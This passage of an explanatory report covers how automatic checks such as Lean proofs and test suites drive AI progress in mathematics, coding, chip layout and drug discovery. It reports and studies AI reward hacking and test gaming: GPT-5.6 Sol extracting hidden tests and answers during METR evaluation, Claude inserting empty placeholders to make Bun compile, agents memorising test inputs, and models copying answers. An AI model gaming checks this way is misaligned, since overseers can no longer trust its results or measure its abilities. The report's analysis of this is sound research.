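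1. A version of Google's Gemini model translates about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It translates many of them in several ways, which produces about 80 million formal statements.
2. AlphaProof searches for a proof or a disproof of each statement.
3. Lean checks every step.
4. AlphaProof trains on the successful attempts, then returns to the unsolved statements with an improved network.

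Mistranslated statements do little harm in training, because AlphaProof can still learn from a valid proof of the wrong statement. For especially hard problems, it generates many variants, such as simpler cases, and trains on these before trying the original again.

AlphaEvolve searches for mathematical objects, such as Wei's packing of 11 hexagons, instead of proofs. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores the results. A language model receives some of the better programs, along with their scores, and generates changes to the code. AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version and keeps a varied collection of good ones for the next round. The language model doesn't learn during the search, so all the improvement comes from selecting and building on good programs.

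For the hexagons, AlphaEvolve reduced the side of the outer hexagon from 3.943 to 3.931. DeepMind tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems and reported that it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. The record is impressive, although DeepMind chose the problems. The score also can't prove that 3.931 is the smallest possible side.

### Olympiad medals

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets top school students six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest, and a separate DeepMind geometry system solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. People first translated the problems into formal language by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. The proof assistant Lean could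 also have checked solutions to the two unsolved problems, both in combinatorics.

On the 2025 Olympiad problems, a version of Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35 points, enough for gold, within the contestants' time limit. They solved the same five problems and wrote their answers in ordinary prose, so people had to grade them. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's answers, while OpenAI asked three former medallists to mark its model's answers.

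The 2025 systems did better than AlphaProof without writing proofs that Lean could check. This supports Amodei's view that skills can carry over from automatically checked tasks to others. But neither company published full details of its training, so the results don't show how much the systems were trained on automatically checked problems.

### FrontierMath: hard questions with known answers

Epoch AI, a research organisation, asked mathematicians to write the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark. When the hardest section, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later solved 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6% in September 2026.

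The last score comes from a corrected set that Epoch released in June 2026. According to systems-analysis.ru, the set has 43 Tier 4 problems, and the main score leaves out the two that are public, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 out of 41. The changes make the scores hard to compare exactly, but flawed problems can't explain the early failures. Epoch's correction dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and even if the same share of Tier 4 had been impossible to get right, a perfect system could still have scored about 58%.

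OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems in use when Epoch tested GPT-5 Pro. Over two runs, the model solved five of the 20 problems OpenAI couldn't see and three of the 28 it could. These results show no sign that access helped GPT-5 Pro, though they don't rule out that it helped later models.

A computer marks each FrontierMath answer against a known one, so somebody has already solved every problem using existing methods. With an open problem, nobody knows whether existing methods are enough, or even whether the conjecture is true. A system can get credit on FrontierMath for the right number without being able to prove it.

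A benchmark of open problems needs another way to mark answers. Epoch's earlier set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, required each answer to be an object that a custom program could test. But Epoch estimated that 10–40% of the problems had no solution of the required kind, and it removed two in July 2026 because their checking programs weren't reliable enough. Most open problems don't fit this format, because they require a general proof.

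### Sixty-eight open Erdős problems

FrontierMath Erdős, released in September 2026, uses Lean instead. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, picked 68 of the 652 still open, choosing conjectures he considered especially interesting and difficult. Each system had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a Lean proof or disproof that Comparator accepted.

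GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the list in advance and reported every failure, so this 3% is a real success rate, which can't be calculated from announced breakthroughs alone.

They also gave Astra further attempts, often with more money, and it eventually settled five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
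| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, from 1931, is about sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The powers of two work, as in {1, 2, 4, 8}, but {3, 5, 6, 7} also works and has a smaller largest number. Erdős conjectured that in any such set of *n* numbers, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2^*n* when *n* is large enough.

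Astra failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other conjectures. If every attempt had a 3% chance of success, about five of them should have succeeded. So the 3% is better read as the share of these problems that Astra can solve at that price than as its chance of solving any particular one. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) called such breakthroughs "real but still fairly uncommon".

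The test may underestimate Astra's mathematical ability because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Mathlib lacked a deep theorem the proof relied on.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, including Astra's five. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release of proofs. The page counts solutions by anyone, with any amount of computing power, so the total isn't a benchmark score of 25%. But none of the 68 had a known solution in August, so Astra's low success rate was a poor guide to what other systems would achieve within two months.

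### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow must stay smooth or can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) a proof that such a flow can blow up, along with a version in Lean. In this proof, an outside force drives the fluid, as the prize rules allow. The case with no outside force remained open.

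The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI had started an unreleased model on all six remaining Millennium problems a week earlier. Up to 10,000 copies ran at once for about 88 hours, and the Navier–Stokes work cost millions of dollars. Writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours, so OpenAI seems to have used Lean to confirm a finished argument, whereas AlphaProof uses it to guide each step.

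People had also come close to a solution. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent nearly a year on related problems with help from AI, and Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had benefited from their work. At first, OpenAI couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts. The dispute affects how much credit the AI deserves, but not whether the proof is correct.

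In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the proof but had learned little from its dense 166 pages. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code and the paper don't contain the same proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The formal check therefore supports the theorem but doesn't show that the argument in the paper is right. The Clay Institute has said the problem has "apparently been settled", but its rules require at least two years between publication and any award.

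### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each family answered one problem, the success rate would be about 9%. But some families contain only partial results, and OpenAI chose both the problems and the results to publish, so this figure is much harder to interpret than the Erdős score.

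About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. Buzzard warned in a mid-November post that nobody had yet systematically tested whether that code proved the right statements, so even these papers were not fully verified. An OpenAI representative said the company had published about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

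Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three papers because a sign error in one also undermined the other two. It corrected 14 more. None of the withdrawn papers had Lean code. A sign error is easy to miss in prose, but Lean would have rejected the faulty step.

Lean also can't show that a result is new or how a system found it. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager said that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found solutions that other people had already published. OpenAI says that a single AI agent produced nearly every paper in the 2026 release from a single prompt. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

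### Yang–Mills and the Riemann hypothesis

Outside experts have since checked two other major results more thoroughly. In late October OpenAI announced a proof of the first half of another Millennium problem, which asks whether Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, is free of contradictions. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists confirmed in November that the statement in the Lean code matched the problem. They published the roughly million-line code but not the 1,147-page prose proof, which they said they didn't fully understand.

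On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis concerns how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate, and many published theorems assume it. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

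This check avoided the main weakness of formal proofs, because the statement was already in Mathlib and experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, relative to standard set theory, that they can't accept a false theorem. An error is still conceivable, but these checks give far stronger evidence of correctness than human referees could for a new proof of this length.

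This result is weaker evidence about what AI can do alone. Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem, although he writes that Claude then "far outpaced me", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*. He says he doesn't yet fully understand the proof. On the same day, he and Buckmaster also claimed a Navier–Stokes blowup without an outside force, but they had not yet released a data file needed to check it.

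By late November, AI had therefore apparently helped to settle two of the six Millennium problems that were open at the start of September, and half of another. Lean could check a proof of any of the six, so verifiability doesn't explain why AI made progress on these first. Earlier human work may explain part of it. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Lausanne, told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be next, and OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official Yang–Mills problem, sees no similar groundwork for the second half of that problem, which concerns the masses of particles, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

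## Software: when the tests are incomplete

Programmers check most code by running it. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one, and a test suite is a collection of tests. Many suites finish in seconds and need no human judgment, so coding comes close to meeting Wei's five conditions. The condition it meets least well is low noise. Unlike Lean, which checks every step of a proof, a test suite checks only the cases that somebody thought to include.

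### Rewarding code that passes its tests

Reinforcement learning on code resembles AlphaProof's training, with a test suite in place of Lean. The model reads a problem and writes several programs. A computer tests each program and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. Suppose two of eight programs pass, so the average reward is 0.25. In one common method, each passing program counts as 0.75 above average and each failing one as 0.25 below. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the passing programs more likely and the failing ones less likely.

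Take this attempt at a function that should put a list of numbers in ascending order:

```
def sort(xs):
    for i in range(len(xs) - 1):
        if xs[i] > xs[i + 1]:
            xs[i], xs[i + 1] = xs[i + 1], xs[i]
    return xs
```

It goes through the list once and swaps any neighbours that are in the wrong order. Suppose the suite contains five tests:

| Input | Expected output | Actual output |
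| --- | --- | --- |
| [] | [] | [] |
| [7] | [7] | [7] |
| [2, 1] | [1, 2] | [1, 2] |
| [3, 1, 2] | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3] |
| [1, 4, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [1, 2, 3, 4] |

The function passes every test, but it is wrong. Given [3, 2, 1], it returns [2, 1, 3], because it goes through the list only once. It correctly sorts four of the six possible orders of three different numbers, but only 512 of the 3,628,800 orders of ten.

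This function would earn the same reward as a correct one. So would a function that looked up the five expected answers in a table instead of sorting. The first function has an ordinary bug and the second is reward hacking, but training reinforces both.

Tests can also reject correct programs. If a test calls `sort_list` but the problem doesn't specify that name, a correct function named `sort` gets a reward of 0.

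### Porting Bun in 11 days

AI can do a very large job quickly when it has a thorough test suite. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and its command-line tool is downloaded over 22 million times a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. The work took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

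Bun's tests were already written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same suite could check both versions. On one Linux system, the suite contained 60,624 tests that made nearly 1.4 million checks. For each failing test, Sumner had one copy of Claude propose a fix, two others look for faults in it and a fourth apply their suggestions. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner accepted the new version only when every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted.

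The project had other checks too. The old code showed what each new file should do, and the Rust compiler, which turns the code into a runnable program, rejects several kinds of memory error that Zig allows. But when Sumner asked Claude to get the code to compile, it again took a shortcut and replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. He stopped this by telling the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a long comment to justify it.

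The finished port passed every test but still introduced 19 known regressions, bugs in things that had worked before. Sumner says his team has fixed them all. In one case, a line that updated a list of files sat inside a check that Rust leaves out of release builds, the versions people normally use, so the feature worked in debugging builds but broke in release builds. The tests had also missed bugs in the old version, and Sumner counts 128 that the new version fixes.

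Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the port looking good, but some outside evidence supports him. He says that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has used the port since June, and Willison (2026) found the version number of the then unreleased Bun in his own copy of the tool. Sumner's estimate of a year is also plausible. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that a rewrite expected to take nine months can take more than two years because developers keep adding features to the old program, which they have little time to do during an 11-day port.

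But translating a program is an unusually favourable task for AI. Bun's developers had spent years deciding what the program should do and writing tests for it. Someone starting a new program has neither a working version to copy nor a million checks of its behaviour.

### Two benchmarks with broken tests

SWE-bench Verified, for a long time the standard coding benchmark, has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the code and a description of the problem, such as a bug report. Its solution has to pass hidden tests, which the project's developers wrote for their own fix.

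OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, or 82 of them:

- In 49 problems, the tests required particular details that a correct solution didn't need. One suite imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so solutions that used another name failed.
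- In 26 problems, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.
- The other seven had various other flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to these 138 difficult problems. The 82 flawed ones make up 16% of the full benchmark. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest score without it would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. The audit was much better at finding tests that reject correct solutions than tests that accept wrong ones, because it covered problems that a model often failed.

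Every model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes. Flawed tests therefore lowered scores while memorised answers raised them, and the size of each effect can't be worked out from the final score.

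OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew that advice in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents working with a human researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4%), while a team of engineers counted 249 (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

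The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the others would score only 70%, so the best model must have passed some broken ones. Some of those passes could be due to tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Models may also have copied answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' saved histories.

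### One model, three time horizons

Cheating can make it almost impossible to say how capable a model is. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures models' ability at software tasks by a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task that a model is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

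METR (2026) typically gives a model eight attempts at each task, marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and fits a curve to the results. The curve is equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert *t* hours, *h* is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. With *h* = 8 and β = 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on a two-hour task, 50% on an eight-hour task and 20% on a 32-hour task.

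In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

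| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these values robust. The first is too low if Sol could have solved some of the tasks honestly, and too high if METR failed to detect some cheating. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the second interval is so wide. The third value gives Sol credit for tasks it didn't solve as intended, and is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

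The treatment of Sol's cheating changed its time horizon by a factor of at least 24. Other choices matter much less. For example, METR (2026) warned in January that different conventions for timing the human experts could change a time horizon by a factor of more than 1.25.

METR instead judged Sol's ability from the general trend in AI and benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

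### Measuring reward hacking

Researchers can study gaming of tests more easily when they keep a second suite that the model never sees. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write 30 large programs, from a reader for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests that mostly checked one feature at a time. The hidden tests combined those features, as a real user would. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group results, while a hidden test would do both in one request.

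The researchers define the reward hacking gap as

Δ = visible tests passed (%) − hidden tests passed (%)

An agent that passes 98% of the visible tests and 55% of the hidden ones has a gap of 43 points. The hidden tests add no new requirements, and for every task the researchers supplied a program that passes both suites.

Nearly all the agents' programs did very well on the visible tests, but with Claude Code the average gap was still about 43 to 48 points. Gaps tended to be larger for larger programs. The 90th percentile, a gap that only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the supplied program. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so gaps still varied a lot among programs of similar length. Giving agents more attempts to improve their code didn't reliably help, and in several settings the worst gaps grew.

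One agent asked to write a compiler produced 2,900 lines of code that memorised the test inputs. That is clearly reward hacking, like the table of sorted lists. But Zhao and colleagues count the entire gap as reward hacking, including cases where an agent failed to make the parts of a program work together. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but that would also happen if the gaps came from honest mistakes. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't by itself evidence of reward hacking. SpecBench is better evidence of how much visible tests overstate code quality than of how often agents cheat.

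*Countdown-Code* measures cheating more directly, using a monitor that reads each solution along with both sets of tests and judges whether the model was gaming the visible ones. The researchers first trained models in a small artificial environment where hacking was possible, then gave them programming problems with at most three visible tests each. Training increased the rate of cheating in every model. The rate was highest in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, where 41% of the solutions that passed the visible tests involved cheating. The cheating had therefore generalised to problems outside the original training, which is a harmful form of the generalisation that Amodei hopes for.

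These figures don't give a general rate of reward hacking in coding, because the rate depends on the model, the task and how easy the tests are to exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), citing earlier work, notes that hacking alone can sometimes produce near-perfect scores on major benchmarks.

### More code than releases

If software only needed to pass tests, faster coding should lead to a similar increase in finished programs. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) looked for such an increase among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The study compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

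The table shows how much each measure rose after developers adopted all three kinds of tool in the study: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work on their own.

| Measure | Level after adoption (1 = no change) |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
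| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. The comparison is slightly unfair to AI. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for agents that work on their own, because those agents can't release software directly. Without them, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than the 30% for releases.

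Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at each stage. An elasticity of zero would mean the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, while a high value would mean one could easily replace the other. At 0.25, a large increase in code does little good unless people have more time to deal with it.

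The study doesn't test whether incomplete tests cause this bottleneck. They probably contribute, since people review code partly because passing the tests doesn't show that it works. But a developer might also delay a release to improve the design or wait for a colleague. The main data on agents end in December 2025, so the study can't show how much more the 2026 models have helped.

### Would better tests be enough?

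Better tests would solve the problem for the sorting function. A program could generate thousands of random lists and check that each output is in order and contains exactly the same numbers as the input. The faulty function would fail almost at once, because it sorts only about one in 7,000 random lists of ten different numbers. Programmers could also use Lean to prove that a function sorts every list, provided they state the goal correctly. If they required only that the output be in order, a function that always returned an empty list would pass.

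Stronger checks help with real programs too. Since the port, Bun's developers have run its parsers (the parts that read code and data files) on automatically generated inputs 100 billion times. These runs have led to around 15 proposed fixes. The Rust compiler rules out some memory errors for every input, but this guarantee doesn't cover the roughly 4% of Bun's code that developers have marked as unsafe.

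But even enormous test suites cover a tiny share of what most programs can do. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 10^22 years. Testers have to choose a sample, and an agent that trains or searches against that sample can find programs that work only on it. Keeping some tests hidden reduces this risk, but those tests also need good security, because GPT-5.6 Sol gained access to hidden tests.

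The history of SWE-bench is a reason to doubt that careful people will get the tests right. To create SWE-bench Verified, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems and kept only 500, yet at least 82 of those had serious flaws. OpenAI recommended the benchmark's successor, then withdrew the recommendation five months later. It partly blames the origin of the tests, which developers had written to check one particular change rather than to judge every possible solution. OpenAI recommends asking experienced programmers to write new tests for the purpose, and says that AI now makes flaws easier to find. Tests written and checked this way should be considerably better.

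AI can also write tests and review code. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) lists coding among the tasks where checking is easier than solving, and notes that tests written by a language model can verify larger systems to an extent. Its main concern, that using one model to check another is circular, is about tasks such as translation, where checking is nearly as hard as solving. Bun's experience fits this view of code. The reviewing copies of Claude caught real errors that the compiler had accepted, including one that would have made the program release the same memory twice. They saw only the proposed change, without the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. Still, copies of one model may share a blind spot, as the two sides did in KataGo's self-play.

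Better tests will probably close most of the gap where somebody can state exactly what a program should do, or an older version already does it. Wei's law is well supported in those cases, but less so for new software, because the people who want it often discover what they need only after trying it. Even a program that does exactly what its developer intended may be of little use to anyone else. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of them.

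## Real-world goals: chip layout, drug discovery, research and persuasion

Google trained a program to lay out computer chips much as DeepMind trained AlphaZero, by scoring every attempt automatically. But Google's score only estimates how well the finished chip will work, whereas the score in Go is the goal itself.

### Chip layout and its proxy score

Chip designers must place large blocks called macros, many of them memory, and much smaller logic gates called standard cells. The positions of the macros affect how much wire and power the chip uses and how fast it can run. In 2021 Google researchers claimed in *Nature* that their reinforcement learning program, later named AlphaChip, could place macros in under six hours, with results "superior or comparable" to those of human designers on every key measure.

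AlphaChip divides the chip into a grid and places the macros one at a time. A simpler method then arranges the standard cells in clusters, and the program calculates

cost = W + 0.5D + 0.5C

Here *W* estimates wire length, *D* measures how crowded the parts are, and *C* measures congestion, or how many wires compete for the same space. The reward is the negative of the cost, so training favours layouts with a low cost. The weights come from a replication by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which they have since revised. They chose the weight for *D* on the advice of Google engineers.

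Commercial design software can check a layout more accurately by placing every cell, routing every wire and measuring the result. But this takes much longer than calculating the cost, and training involves scoring about 100,000 layouts (400 rounds of 256 each).

The table shows how far the two checks can diverge. It compares three layouts of one processor with 220 macros, in 7-nanometre technology. Lower is better in every column. Simulated annealing is a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements, but sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck.

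| Layout by | Proxy cost | Wire (metres) | Power (milliwatts) | Total lateness of signals (nanoseconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaChip | 0.908 | 8.88 | 1,569 | 1,449 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.808 | 7.27 | 1,547 | 425 |
| Human experts | 1.186 | 6.52 | 1,536 | 357 |

The human layout has the worst proxy cost and the best result on all three final measures.

Cheng and colleagues also compared 30 AlphaChip layouts of a smaller processor. Kendall's τ between proxy cost and final wire length was 0.40, so the layout with the lower proxy cost had less wire in about 70% of pairs. For how late signals arrived, τ was only 0.09, or about 55% of pairs, barely better than guessing. All 30 layouts had fairly low proxy costs, so the correlation would probably look stronger across a wider range. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Google's reply to an earlier version of the study, Goldie, Mirhoseini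 and Dean (2024) argue that weak correlations are common in machine learning, since language models also train on a noisy goal, predicting the next word. That is true, but a score that hardly tracks timing gives a program little guidance on how to improve it.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

In 2022 a second team at Google claimed that well-tuned annealing beat AlphaChip. Google declined to publish the team's paper because, according to Goldie and colleagues, an internal committee found that the data didn't support the paper's conclusions. The first version of Cheng and colleagues' study also favoured annealing, but Goldie and colleagues replied that Cheng's team hadn't run AlphaChip properly. The revised study deals with most of their objections.

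| Google's objection | Revised study |
| --- | --- |
| No pre-training on other chips | Starts from the pre-trained weights that Google released in 2024 |
| 26 processes collecting experience, where Google used 512 | Uses 256, and trains for longer |
| Eight GPUs, where Google used 16 | Still uses eight, with the same batch size as Google |
| Training stopped too early | Doubles the recommended number of rounds |
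| Chips in old 45- and 12-nanometre technology | Adds 7-nanometre designs |

Annealing still reached a lower proxy cost than pre-trained AlphaChip in six of nine cases and used less wire in seven, although AlphaChip had better timing in six. Human experts beat AlphaChip on the final measures in five of six cases with larger designs. In one case AlphaChip used 24 times as much computing as annealing. On the one test chip that Google has made public, annealing reached a cost of 0.750. Cheng and colleagues got AlphaChip's cost down to 0.761, better than the 0.787 from Google's reference run, so they were probably running the program correctly.

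The best evidence for AlphaChip is that Google uses it. Goldie and colleagues report that three successive generations of Google's TPU chips contained 10, 15 and 25 of its layouts. In a blind internal comparison on 20 TPU blocks, AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. Google has little reason to put inferior layouts into chips it depends on. But outsiders can't repeat these tests, because the TPU designs are private and the tools' licences generally forbid published comparisons.

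*Nature* investigated the original paper and published an addendum in 2024, which Goldie and colleagues say upheld their work, but the critics were not satisfied. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*, chip-design researcher Igor Markov says that some of the code is still missing and that nobody can reproduce the results without Google's private data. Another critic, Patrick Madden, pointed out in *Communications of the ACM* that Google could settle the matter by running the public benchmarks itself.

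Both sides' results could be right, because Google pre-trained AlphaChip on 20 TPU blocks and it may do better on similar blocks than on the public designs. But the best independent tests contradict the broader claim that its layouts are superhuman. AlphaChip also usually did worse than annealing on the proxy cost itself, so having a fast automatic score didn't make reinforcement learning the best way to improve it.

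*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) argues for replacing the formula with a reward learned from layouts by human experts, noting that power delivery and electrical characteristics also affect the quality of a layout. A learned reward could capture goals that nobody has managed to write down, but it may not give a higher score to a layout that is better than the experts' own.

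### From a protein structure to a medicine

A chip designer can check a layout accurately by running the full design software. In drug discovery, the accurate check is a trial in patients, which comes after a long series of less reliable checks. The times in the table are typical but vary a lot between diseases.

| Step | Question | Time for a reliable check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose a target, usually a protein | Will acting on it help patients? | Years, because only trials in patients can settle it |
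| Find the target's structure | Is the predicted shape right? | Often months of laboratory work |
| Design a molecule | Does it bind strongly to the target and little else? | Days or weeks, once chemists have made it |
| Test it in cells and animals | Is it likely to be safe in people? | Months or years |
| Phase 1 trial | Do people tolerate it? | About a year |
| Phase 2 trial | Does it seem to help patients? | One to three years |
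| Phase 3 trial | Do the benefits outweigh the harms? | Several years |

AlphaFold mainly speeds up the second step. In the third step, a computer can score a design in seconds, but only by estimating how the molecule will behave. CASP16 showed that estimates of binding strength are still unreliable. No step has a check that is both fast and accurate enough for a program to practise as AlphaZero did.

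Rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs, probably has the strongest clinical result of any drug that AI helped to design from the start. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The volume of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres among the 18 who took 60 milligrams once a day, and fell by 20 millilitres among the 17 on placebo. The trial was designed mainly to test safety, and groups this small can differ by chance, so a larger trial is needed to confirm the benefit.

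Other candidates have failed at the same stage. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment was safe but didn't reduce itching or inflammation in a 2023 trial, and in 2025 Recursion dropped a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain after early signs of benefit faded. Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib succeeded in phase 3 trials in late 2025, but its designers relied heavily on physics simulations, so it counts as an AI success only on a broad definition. By the end of 2025, no regulator had approved a drug whose target and molecule both came from AI.

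In a *Drug Discovery Today* paper, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted trial results up to 2023 for AI-discovered molecules. Of the 24 that had completed phase 1, 21 succeeded, well above the usual industry rate. In phase 2 only four of ten succeeded, which is about average. This roughly fits the idea that AI helps most where checks are fast. Laboratory tests can catch many of the chemical problems that make a drug intolerable, but they can't show whether the target matters in the disease. Ten trials are too few for a confident conclusion, since four successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

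### Research questions with no answer key

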